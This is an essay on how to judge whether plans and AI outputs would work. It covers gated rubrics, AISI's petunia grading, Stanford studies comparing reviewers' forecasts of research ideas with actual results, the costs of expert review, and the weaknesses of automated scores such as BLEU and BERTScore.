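Once the model adds a filter to its plan for the battery pump, the plan includes everything that would be on a good checklist. A reviewer still has to predict whether the grower's 60 tomato plants will be alive when she gets home, because that can't be looked up.

A forecast can be checked against what happens only if its terms are clear. "Would this work?" doesn't specify who will carry out the plan, what they will have to work with, or what counts as success. If the plan named the wrong hose connector, an irrigation fitter could still get the pump running with spares from his van, but the grower couldn't. A better question is whether the grower could set up the pump in a day with the parts listed, and whether at least 55 plants would survive the two weeks.

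Reviewers who give a probability that a plan will work can find out later how good their judgement is. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the plan worked and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the plan works and 0.81 if it fails. Saying 50 percent scores 0.25 either way, so a reviewer whose average is above 0.25 would have scored better by giving that answer for every plan.

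### Why errors don't average out

Suppose setting up the pump takes twelve steps, from charging the battery to fitting the last emitter, and each has a 95 percent chance of going right. If the plan needs all twelve, and they succeed or fail independently, its chance of working is

0.95^12 = 0.54

or 54 percent. The average step is still 95 percent reliable, and a reviewer who has found each step sound may well have that figure in mind. For a 90 percent chance overall, every step would have to be 99.1 percent reliable.

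A single bad step can make a whole plan fail, whereas a list of twelve facts with one error still gives the reader eleven true ones. An irrigation plan with eleven good steps delivers no water if the emitter is closed. Averaging the steps' chances of success hides the weakest step. If eleven steps each have a 99 percent chance of working and one has a 30 percent chance, the average is 93 percent, but the plan has only a 27 percent chance of working, assuming the steps are independent.

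The steps in a real plan are seldom independent. If every failure had the same cause, such as a grower who can't follow the wiring diagram, the steps would fail together and the plan could have a 95 percent chance of working. If no two steps ever failed together, the chance would be 40 percent, because the twelve 5 percent chances of failure would add up to 60 percent.

A second attempt makes a larger difference. If the grower notices each failure and can repeat the step once with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time, and the whole plan 97 percent. That might be realistic for a leaking joint, but retrying wouldn't help with low pressure, because the R2s would stay shut the second time too. For each step, a reviewer should therefore ask whether anyone would notice a failure in time and be able to fix it.

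### Adding points and setting gates

Most rubrics add up points, which suits a list of facts better than a plan. If the original greenhouse answer had its flow corrected and the nightshades removed, it would lose only the three points for pressure on the seven-point rubric. It would score 57 percent even though the plants would die.

A gated score avoids this by multiplying the points by a gate, *g*, which is 1 if the plan has every essential and 0 if it lacks one:

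score = g × (sum of points)

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate to train a system that writes research proposals. It averages three scores: a language model's rating of the proposal, the proposal's similarity to what human researchers proposed for the same problem, and the overlap between the works each cites. A proposal that scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.7 if it passes the gate and zero if it doesn't.

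What the gate checks matters more than the formula. For the part of the system that writes the final proposal, the gate checks structure, compliance with the task, citations and tool use. A tidy proposal for a method that can't work could therefore pass the gate and lose only some of its points.

Gates also make a rubric's faults more harmful. If pressure at the emitters were a gate, for example, the watering-can answer would score zero. A gate should therefore name the required result and leave the method open. Reviewers' mistakes also compound across gates. If a plan has to pass five gates, and reviewers recognize a met requirement 90 percent of the time, a perfect plan will pass all five only 59 percent of the time. Organizers should use few gates and have more than one person check them.

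### The petunia task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, scores long plans using both pass/fail gates and points. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink illustrate this method with a request for instructions on genetically engineering petunias. The plants must resist a pesticide, and the modification must not spread to other plants.

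An automated grader scores each plan from 0 to 10, and each score includes the requirements of all the lower ones. To score 1, a plan has to identify the enzyme that the pesticide disables and put the gene for the resistant version where pollen won't carry it. The grader works up from the lowest score until the plan fails a requirement, then returns the last score the plan fully met, so one missing requirement limits the score however good the rest of the plan is.

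The threshold for feasibility is a score of 5. A plan that scores lower lacks something fundamental and would not succeed without a correction. Above 5, a higher score means a better chance of success, up to almost 100 percent at 10. A small group of experts estimated these chances, and Pencharz and colleagues would prefer the consensus of a larger group.

The ladder estimates whether a plan would work as written, but it stops at the first failure, so two very different plans can get the same score. Pencharz and colleagues describe two plans that both score 2 because they lack the same component. With that component, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. The grader therefore also gives partial credits to show how much of a plan is worth keeping. It treats the requirements from all the rungs as one list, assigns each 1 to 4 points, and reports the percentage of points earned.

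The grader marks each plan ten times, and AISI uses the median. This removes the effect of an occasional odd grading. But if the grader reads a requirement too generously every time, the median will be too high as well.

That seems to have happened with the petunias. The grader rated 86 percent of plans feasible for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from late 2024, and 61 percent for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each task, AISI randomly draws five of the plans the grader has passed and gives them to two human experts. The experts downgraded more than 70 percent of the petunia plans they saw.

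A common reason for the experts to disagree with the grader was that a plan did not name its vector, which carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required a named vector, but the grader tended to accept a generic one. The experts followed the rubric closely rather than using their own discretion, so their check measured how well the grader applied the rubric, not how many plans would have failed. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector matters much for success. If it doesn't, they would drop the requirement, and if it does, they would tell the grader that a generic vector is wrong.

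Whether such an omission makes the plan fail depends on who has to supply the missing detail. "Fit emitters that open at low pressure" is enough for an irrigation fitter, but the grower might fit the R2s she already has.

Pencharz and colleagues don't say how many of the downgraded plans fell below 5. In the worst case, if all of them did and the same rate applied to o1-preview, its 86 percent would fall to less than 26 percent. The grader also makes the opposite mistake, giving a low score to any valid approach that the rubric doesn't list. The experts couldn't find these mistakes because they saw only plans that had passed.

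According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute scored protocols on the 10-point scale, then had selected ones carried out in a real laboratory to validate the scores. It reports that models have been producing feasible protocols since late 2024, but not how many protocols it tried or how many failed. Successes among high-scoring protocols would show that such protocols can work, but checking whether 5 is the right cutoff would also require trying a few that scored 3 or 4.

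### What reviewers made of research ideas

Three Stanford researchers have run the most thorough comparison of experts' forecasts with results. In the first stage, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts reviewed written research ideas about prompting, which means finding better ways to word requests to language models. There were 49 ideas by human researchers, 49 that a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and ranked highest, and 49 that one of the three researchers picked from the program's output. A language model rewrote every idea in the same style, and in a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time.

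The review form separated feasibility from expected effectiveness. Feasibility was whether a typical PhD student in computer science could carry out the idea in one to two months, with plenty of access to commercial models but few graphics processors. Expected effectiveness was how likely the idea was to work well, for example by beating existing methods. A plan has to do well on both. The original greenhouse plan was feasible in the form's sense, because the grower could easily screw the timer to the tap and open the tap, but it would have had no effect.

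The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. On the 10-point scale, feasibility averaged 6.34 for the AI ideas and 6.61 for the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers complained that some AI ideas were too vague to judge and that others needed too many resources. One idea required further training of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, which would hardly be possible for a student with few graphics processors.

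Such problems had almost no influence on the overall score. The overall score had a correlation of 0.097 with feasibility, compared with 0.854 with excitement, 0.725 with novelty and 0.642 with expected effectiveness. The reviewers did see differences in feasibility, since their feasibility scores varied at least as much as their novelty scores. But the form defined the overall score mostly by an idea's chances at major AI conferences, and reviewers may have reasoned that conferences reward exciting ideas. An organizer who wants to know whether plans can be carried out has to ask about feasibility and report the answers separately from the overall score.

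The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. The halves agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences agreed 66.0 and 71.9 percent of the time.

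Automated rankers did no better. The best, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare ideas in pairs, matched the reviewers' average scores 53.3 percent of the time. The other four did so between 43.3 and 51.7 percent of the time. All five percentages are consistent with a test set of 60 ideas. If the set was that size, the best ranker judged 32 ideas correctly, two more than random guessing would average and within two ideas of the human figure. The same ranker did much better on conference papers rewritten as proposals, picking the accepted paper from a pair 71.4 percent of the time.

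Two experts who scored 50 proposals for *IdeaScientist* agreed with each other somewhat more than the Stanford reviewers did, but the correlation between their scores was still only 0.56. The three best automated judges correlated at 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average, which makes them a reasonable substitute for one expert's opinion. But nobody carried out the proposals, so these correlations don't show whether the experts or the judges were right.

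### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In the second stage, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a random idea without being told whether it came from a human or an AI. They had three months and spent about 100 hours each on average, which makes this kind of test expensive. Each wrote up the experiments in a short paper. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the papers and the code.

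| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and by 0.05 for the human ones. The AI ideas also fell significantly further on the other three scores. When reviewers had only the written ideas, they often assumed that an idea would succeed and judged how good it would be if it did. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Once there were results, almost all the reviewers considered them. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which reviewers had rarely mentioned before.

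Paper scores also poorly predicted how individual ideas would score later. The correlations were mostly weak, and the one for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative.

The study establishes that the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. The evidence that AI plans look better than they are, and that human plans don't, is weaker than the table suggests. With only 43 projects, the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly when each idea counted once. They did differ significantly when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence.

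Some of that fall may be due to chance in which ideas were carried out. Across all the ideas in the first stage, expected effectiveness averaged 5.48 for the program's top-ranked ideas and 5.10 for the human ones. Among the ideas that people went on to carry out, the AI ideas had averaged 6.00, which was unusually high, and the human ones 4.83, which was somewhat low. If noise in the reviewers' scores caused this, a second set of reviewers would have scored the two groups closer together even without any experiments. Measured from the first-stage averages, the falls would be about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ones. The AI ideas would still have fallen further than the human ones, but by 1 point instead of 1.8.

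The ideas were also all about prompting, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for other fields or for today's far stronger models.

The study's main limitation for judging feasibility, though, is that nobody scored it again after the work was done. Reviewers scored effectiveness at both stages, so the study tests forecasts of how well an idea would work, not of whether a student could carry it out. Indirect evidence from dropouts suggests that nearly all the ideas were feasible. Of the 66 people who started, only one stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out. The other 22 who dropped out did so for personal reasons.

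But the researchers could change experimental details, and they made about three changes per idea. Six of the 24 AI ideas were not practical as written because they called for evaluations by people, often experts or native speakers. The researchers replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed this change. In one case, a reviewer had praised the planned study with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticized the finished project for lacking human evaluation. Leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result.

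### Later tests of forecasts

A related study shows that such forecasts are hard even for specialists. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), 25 researchers predicted which idea in each of 45 published pairs had done better in experiments. Five researchers judged each pair, each taking about nine minutes. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 percent).

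Individual answers matched the majority 75.1 percent of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a shared understanding of the field than it seems.

A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and could search the literature was right on 64.4 percent of the 45 pairs. Models without that training did no better than guessing. The trained system also reached 63.6 percent on ideas that researchers had carried out for the Stanford project, so the texts contained some information that helped to predict the outcome, which the experts had not found in nine minutes.

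Newer models can forecast some results without special training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models proposed 288 changes to working machine-learning programs and the researchers ran each one. Five models saw each proposal with its code and predicted the new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 percent of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Under a simple statistical model, always choosing the idea with the best predicted score would achieve about 70 percent of the gain from choosing the idea that was actually best.

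That is useful for deciding what to try first, but forecast quality varied widely. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one task and 0.39 on another, and GPT-6 Astra went from 0.81 to 0.02. All five models also underestimated large changes. The direction of a change may have been easier to guess than usual, because the researchers had asked for half the ideas to make the program worse. They also excluded ideas whose runs failed, so the test does not measure whether a model can predict that a plan won't run.

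Larger proposals are harder to judge. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the results from 1,099 conference submissions and asked 12 models whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74 percent of the proposals that the conference's reviewers had rated unsound. When told to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved only 20 percent of the unsound proposals, but also only 36 percent of the sound ones. The newest models tested were from early 2026.

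In the same study, human experts judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. They agreed with the reviewers who had seen the full papers on 260 of them, or 80 percent (kappa 0.53), as calculated from the published percentages. They were also stricter, rejecting 50 proposals that the full-paper reviewers had rated sound and accepting 17 that those reviewers had rated unsound. The task was easier than most because Ho and colleagues had left out papers with middling scores or divided reviewers. Still, the result suggests that experts can judge from a plan whether an experiment is well designed, even if they can't tell how it will turn out.

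Automatic scores that don't depend on a close reading of the plan seem less promising. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a test called AI Idea Bench that estimates the feasibility of each step from how often other papers have cited the work behind it. But a step based on heavily cited work can still fail in a particular plan. Polished text can also mislead. In Li and Chen (2026), *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a judge saw only the final texts, and in 10 of 26 pairs it preferred an untested rewrite to the version that researchers had carried out.

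Whether a plan works also depends on who carries it out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models turn research ideas into code and run it. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out its own ideas, 84 percent of them produced a valid result on one task and 90 percent on another. When GPT-5 carried out the same ideas, the figures were 42 and 78 percent. A single feasibility score for those ideas would have been wrong for at least one of the two models.

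Precise instructions reduce this dependence. In a side experiment by Bansal and colleagues, two models carried out the same 66 ideas, and 58 gave nearly the same result with both models. The exceptions included open-ended ideas, for which the two models in effect ran different experiments. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which studies gaps in written research ideas, finds that filling a gap can make the resulting work more faithful to the idea. A reviewer who has to guess what a plan means should say so before estimating how likely it is to work.

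None of these tests compares a human reviewer's feasibility score with what happened when someone tried the plan, so the evidence on how well reviewers predict feasibility is still indirect.

### When to try it

Reviewers can often reject a plan on paper because they need to find only one essential step that can't work, whereas to approve it they have to be right about all of them. They don't have to build the original greenhouse system to learn that its emitters would stay shut. Even a model can spot gross faults. In *SoundnessBench*, GPT-5.4 approved 77 percent of a set of sound proposals, but only 1 percent after the researchers gave the proposals experiments that didn't match their hypotheses.

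A paper review is also enough to pass a plan if people like the intended user have often carried out the same steps in the same combination, and if a failure would be obvious and easy to fix. Repotting a tomato plant meets both conditions. When there are far more plans than anyone could try, a paper review can at least rank them, as long as nobody treats a high rank as proof that a plan would work.

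Somebody should try the plan if it combines familiar parts in a new way, if it is expected to work better than an existing method, or if a failure would go unnoticed until it was too late. The grower's pump meets the first and last conditions. Each part may be reliable, but nobody has run this pump with this filter and 60 R2s, and she will be away when it matters. If a trial could injure someone, as with medical advice, reviewers have to rely on evidence from earlier, properly supervised trials.

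A trial can be much smaller than the plan. The grower could put a jug under the emitter farthest from the tank and run the pump for 15 minutes. An emitter that delivers 4 litres an hour should put one litre in the jug. This tests the pressure but not the battery or the filter, so she should also leave the system running for several days while she is still at home.

Small trials help in research as well. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent a model that predicted which of its candidate solutions were worth running. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing. Both versions took about 15 hours to match the result the original agent reached in 24.

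An organizer with hundreds of plans can try a random sample of those the reviewers passed, along with a few they rejected. The sample has to be larger than one might expect, because even if five out of five plans work, the true success rate could be as low as 55 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If twenty out of twenty work, the rate is above 86 percent at the same confidence.

The people who carry out the plans should resemble the people the plans are for, and should write down every change they make, as the Stanford researchers did. If the grower has to buy a hose connector that the plan didn't mention, the plan did not work as written, even if all 60 plants survive.

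## What expert review costs

Most of the cost of a review is the experts' time, which an organizer can estimate beforehand:

cost = outputs × reviewers per output × hours per review × hourly rate + fixed costs

The fixed costs are those of recruiting and training reviewers, writing rubrics and settling disputes.

Suppose three experts review each of 500 answers from one model, and each review takes 50 minutes at $100 an hour. The 1,500 reviews take 1,250 hours and cost $125,000, or $250 an answer. Testing another model on the same requests costs another $125,000, because experts must review its 500 answers too.

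The time each review takes is the hardest part to estimate. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two answers, while a comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour. The 1,500 reviews would cost $4,750 at the lawyers' pace and $150,000 at an hour each. Timing a few reviews before setting a budget would help narrow that range.

Reviewers usually have other jobs. USC Viterbi's *Handshake Opportunity* (2026), a notice recruiting professors and researchers for AI training work, asked for about 10 hours a week. At that pace, 30 reviewers would need just over four weeks for the 1,250 hours. Fixed costs can also be large. Training each reviewer for four hours would cost $12,000, and spending an hour on a rubric for each of the 500 requests would cost $50,000. If reviewers disagreed on 23 percent of answers and discussed each for 15 minutes, as in the sample text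 in STREAM, that would add $8,625. Including the review hours, the total comes to about $196,000 before recruiting.

Rubrics cost much less when the requests are alike. At $100 an hour, the checklist that *ExpertLongBench* used for 100 civil rights cases would have cost $11 a case.

An organizer who hires reviewers through a platform also pays the platform's share. According to the research firm Sacra, contractors receive 60 to 70 percent of the gross revenue of Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Clients therefore pay roughly 1.4 to 1.7 times what the reviewers get. At that markup, an organizer would pay $179,000 to $208,000 to cover the $125,000 in reviewer pay.

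### How many answers to review

The 500 answers are only a sample of what the model might write, so the share that reviewers pass would differ somewhat with another 500 requests. For a pass rate *p* and *n* answers, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

It is widest when half of the answers pass. The table gives the numbers for that case, at $250 an answer.

| Margin, in percentage points | Answers needed | Cost of reviewing |
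|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | $24,000 |
| 5 | 384 | $96,000 |
| 3 | 1,067 | $267,000 |
| 1 | 9,604 | $2.4 million |

Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. With 500, the margin is 4.4 points.

Comparing two models takes even more answers, because both pass rates are uncertain. If each model answers a different set of 500 requests and passes about half, the margin of error on the difference is 6.2 percentage points. Giving both models the same requests usually narrows the margin, since a request that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

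Published rankings often have this problem. Mercor lists scores for Harvey LAB, a benchmark of 1,749 legal tasks. Gemini 4 Argon scores 27.4 percent, with a margin of error of 5.4 points, and the next four models score between 22.4 and 23.0 percent, with margins of about 5. If these are 95 percent margins and the scores are independent, Argon's 4.4-point lead over the second model has a margin of error of about 7 points. The order of the five models could easily be due to chance.

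Having more reviewers check each answer does little to reduce the margin of error. Using the same 1,500 reviews to check 1,500 answers once each, instead of 500 answers three times each, would reduce it from 4.4 to 2.5 points. But one reviewer's verdict is wrong more often than a majority verdict, and mistakes can shift the result. Suppose 90 percent of the answers are good, and each reviewer judges 85 percent of answers correctly, good or bad. Single reviewers would pass 78 percent of the answers on average. A majority of three would pass 85 percent if their mistakes were independent, which is closer to the true 90 percent.

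If the true rate is near 50 percent, mistakes in the two directions roughly cancel, and single reviews are better value. An organizer could also have one person judge every answer and a second person judge a tenth of them to measure agreement. For 500 answers, that would cost about $46,000 instead of $125,000.

### Judging an idea and carrying it out

The two Stanford studies of research ideas published their pay rates, so readers can compare the cost of judging an idea on paper with the cost of trying it. In the first study, Si and colleagues paid $25 per review. The reviews covered 130 different ideas, with 17 of the AI ideas appearing in both AI groups. In the second, they paid people by the hour to carry out the ideas, with a bonus for finishing, and then paid reviewers $50 per review.

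| | Judged on paper | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 130 | 43 |
| Carrying out the ideas | None | 4,388 hours at $20 = $87,764 |
| Bonuses | None | 43 at $600 = $25,800 |
| Reviews | 298 at $25 = $7,450 | 181 at $50 = $9,050 |
| Total | $7,450 | $122,614 |
| Per idea | $57 | $2,851 |

Judging an idea on paper took, on average, a little over two reviews of 32 minutes each. Carrying out an idea cost 50 times as much. The true ratio is higher because the cost of carrying out ideas leaves out computing, which the researchers reimbursed, and any payments to the 23 people who started but didn't finish.

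It also reflects unusually cheap labour. The people who carried out the ideas earned about $26 an hour, including the bonus, but they could keep their projects, and several turned them into papers. An organizer with nothing similar to offer would probably have to pay more. At $100 an hour, the 4,388 hours alone would cost about $439,000, or more than $10,000 an idea.

The $122,614 would have bought about 4,900 more reviews on paper, or 38 for each idea. That many reviews would have averaged out most of the differences between reviewers, but would not have corrected a mistake they shared, such as assuming that an idea would succeed. Reviewing every idea on paper and trying a random 20 would be a cheaper compromise, costing about $64,500 in total at the Stanford rates.

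Trying a plan sometimes costs less than having an expert review it. An irrigation fitter would probably charge more to read a grower's plan than the grower would spend testing her pump with a jug.

### Pay by field

Hourly rates vary widely, even within one profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing a Bloomberg report from October, lists advertised rates of up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. But Handshake's *Lawyers*, a job posting for evaluating AI-written legal texts, offers lawyers $90 to $110. At these rates for lawyers, the 1,250 hours in the worked case would cost between $112,500 and $500,000.

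In health care, Mercor's *Healthcare Expert* offers $150 an hour for comparing model outputs, while Outlier (2026), another platform, in January advertised up to $120 for writing and answering clinical questions. The notice from USC Viterbi offered researchers in mathematics, science, engineering and medicine $160 to $185. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* offers less, $60 to $80, to people with at least five years in administration, marketing, human resources or accounting. Mercor puts its average contracted rate at $91.

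The job board AITraining.jobs has collected rates more systematically. For *The AI Training Rate Card*, it checked the platforms' public job boards every hour and calculated each platform's median advertised rate over the 28 days to December 4, 2026.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
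| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some platforms hire in countries where pay is lower, which probably explains part of these gaps, but large gaps remain among jobs open to US residents. For law, medicine and finance combined, the median was $300 at one platform and $24 at another. Many of the jobs involve writing questions or model answers instead of reviewing, so the figures are only a starting point for a budget.

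Workers can earn less than advertised rates suggest because work isn't guaranteed and some hours are unpaid. Between March and July 2025, the platform Mindrift advertised more than 5,770 jobs, but the Pulitzer Center (2025) found that it promised no work and that many people waited weeks or months for a task after joining. Mercor's *Physician (Generalist)* directs doctors to a listing that stays open whether or not the company has a project for them. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, reports that the hours Outlier's workers spend on training and in meetings are mostly unpaid. For example, someone who works 20 hours at $100 an hour after five unpaid hours of training earns an average of $80 an hour.

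The limited data on actual pay suggests that doctors who get work receive roughly the advertised rates. Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation* page, where physicians report their pay for AI work, has 23 responses, with a median of $170 an hour and a range of $100 to $420. However, physicians still waiting for a task had no rate to report.

### Why larger reviews stay expensive

Reviewing twice as many answers takes about twice as many hours, and the price of those hours is unlikely to fall, partly because few people can do the work. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* attributes the high pay for experts to a "genuine supply constraint", though Mercor sells experts' time and has a commercial interest in that explanation.

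The supply of experts has grown quickly. Sacra cites earlier disclosures that Mercor paid contractors more than $2 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. Mercor now reports paying more than $4 million a day, at an average of $91 an hour. The figures are rough, and the mix of fields may have changed, but they suggest that Mercor roughly doubled the hours it buys while its average rate rose only about 7 percent. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30 percent of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

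An organizer with enough money can probably find a thousand accountants, but reviewers in a narrow specialty are harder to find. Si and colleagues required reviewers to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue. They advertised in a Slack channel with 1,426 language researchers, posted on social media, and wore T-shirts with sign-up links at a conference. This got them 79 reviewers. They were recruiting from their own field, so an outsider would probably have found it harder.

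The specialists in *ExpertQA* needed about 2.4 minutes to review each sentence of an answer. At that pace, one reviewer would need four hours for a 100-sentence research report, and three reviewers at $100 an hour each would cost about $1,200. Checking only the central claims saves time, but errors elsewhere may go unnoticed.

Better models make fewer errors, so each error costs more to find. Assuming she notices every error, a reviewer working at the ExpertQA pace reads for 24 minutes per error if one sentence in ten is wrong, and for four hours, at a cost of $400, if one in a hundred is wrong. The remaining errors are probably also subtler, because obvious ones are easier for developers to find and remove. An organizer may then need more specialized reviewers, who charge more.

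Measuring rare failures also requires larger samples. To have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a model that fails 1 percent of the time from one that fails 2 percent, an organizer needs about 2,300 answers from each. At $250 an answer, the review costs $575,000 per model. Detecting the difference may well be worth the money, since the second model would fail twice as many users.

Expert reviews are slow compared with the release of new models. The first Stanford study took a year, and the second gave people three months to carry out each idea. By the time the second study appeared in 2025, Anthropic had released newer models than the one that generated the AI ideas. Hiring more reviewers shortens the work but costs more in recruiting and training. Mercor's standing job listings make recruiting easier because the company can draw on doctors who have already applied, but those doctors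 have to wait for work.

Finally, a verdict applies only to the text the reviewer read. If the next model's answer is also to use R2 emitters, a reviewer who remembers the data sheet can check the flow in seconds. If its answer is to water the plants with wicks instead, she has to work out whether wicks can carry a litre a day, and what she learned about the R2 doesn't help.

### Which costs fall with scale

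| Cost | Grows with | Cost per answer in a larger review |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training | The number of reviewers | Falls if the same people do more reviews |
| Rubrics | The number of different requests | Falls if more models answer the same requests |
| Reading and judging | Answers, their length, and reviewers per answer | Stays the same |
| Settling disputes | The number of disagreements | Stays the same |
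| The platform's share | Reviewers' pay | Stays the same unless the client negotiates |

Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* describes a pilot study in which each expert first does a professional task without AI help, then ranks and scores five model outputs for the same task. Doing the task takes 3 to 10 hours, judging the outputs about two, and giving feedback on the study about one. An expert who takes the full 13 hours costs $780 to $1,040, or $156 to $208 per output. If she judged 20 outputs at the same pace, the cost would fall to between $57 and $76 per output, because her own attempt would serve for all of them. It could never fall below $24 to $32, the cost of the 24 minutes she spends judging each one. Tired reviewers make mistakes, which limits how many outputs one expert can judge.

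The minimum cost per model is much higher in the worked case. The rubrics and training cost $62,000 once, while the reviews and disputes cost about $134,000 for every model, so testing one model costs about $196,000. If the same reviewers test ten models on the same requests, the average falls to about $140,000, but it stays above $134,000 however many models they test. In practice, reviewers leave and their replacements need training. The organizer also has to write new requests and rubrics once the old requests are public, because developers may train new models on them.

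## Automated scores and what they lose

In the worked case, reviewing one more model costs about $134,000 in experts' time. Software is far cheaper. In the study that compared o3-mini with crowd workers, o3-mini marked the errors in 1,000 texts for $3.60. The saving is worthwhile only if the score reflects what the experts would have noticed, and each kind of automated score leaves out something different.

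Suppose a doctor has prescribed 5 mg of a drug a day, so the reference answer is "take 5 mg daily". A model writes "take 50 mg daily", which is ten times the prescribed dose.

### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE compare an output with a reference answer by counting the words and runs of words they share. BLEU, which comes from translation, measures how much of the output is in the reference:

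BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from summarization and originally measured how much of the reference appears in the output. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, compares only single words, and researchers often report it as an F1.

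| Output | Words found in "take 5 mg daily" | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| take 50 mg daily | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| one 5 mg tablet every day | 2 of 6 | 0.40 |
| daily mg 5 take | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

ROUGE-1 scores the sentence with the overdose well above a correct paraphrase, and a scrambled sentence above both. All three score zero on BLEU because none shares a three-word run with the reference. BLEU works better on longer texts, but a single wrong word barely lowers the score. If the only error in a 100-word leaflet is a one-word mistake in the dose, the leaflet scores 0.97 on BLEU and 0.99 on ROUGE-1.

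More reference answers would help with the paraphrase. But *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a few references can't cover all the possible good outputs in open-ended tasks. An organizer could add "one 5 mg tablet every day" to the list and still miss "5 mg each morning".

### Similar meanings and likely words

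BERTScore gives credit for words with similar meanings. A language model called BERT turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. BERTScore then pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. It does this in both directions and combines the two averages into an F1 score. Users can choose to give rare words more weight.

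This method gives "every day" credit for matching "daily", so the paraphrase scores higher. The overdose also scores higher. Word counting treats "5" and "50" as different, but both are numbers that come before "mg", so their vectors are probably close. If their similarity were 0.90 and the other three words matched at 0.98, the overdose would score 0.96. Gharsallah and colleagues note that scores of this type often fail to distinguish fluent but invented statements from true ones.

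Probability scores need no reference answer. A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it, and the usual summary, perplexity, is

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(−1/n)

where the q's are the probabilities of the *n* tokens. A low perplexity means that the text is what the model would expect. Lan and colleagues say that these methods assume more probable text is better text, which is reasonable for grammar. For a dose it can be badly wrong. Suppose most patients take 50 mg of this drug, so that the model gives "50" a probability of 0.3 and "5" a probability of 0.2, with 0.5 for each of the other words. Then the overdose has a perplexity of 2.3 and the correct sentence 2.5, and the overdose wins. The advice to ask a neighbour with a watering can would also do poorly if most answers to such questions are about drip lines.

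### Models as graders

An automated grader can score a single output or pick the better of two, and it can explain its reasons in writing. Suppose an output lists a dose of 50 mg when the prescription was for 5 mg. If the prescription is in the prompt, a current model should easily catch the error. If it isn't, the grader has to rely on general information about the drug, and it could miss the error because 50 mg may be a normal dose.

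A rubric can catch an error only if its criteria are specific enough to rule it out. An answer that recommends an overdose would pass "states the dose and how often to take it" but fail "gives the dose as 5 mg." Someone who knows the right dose has to write the second criterion, so the rubric still requires some expert work.

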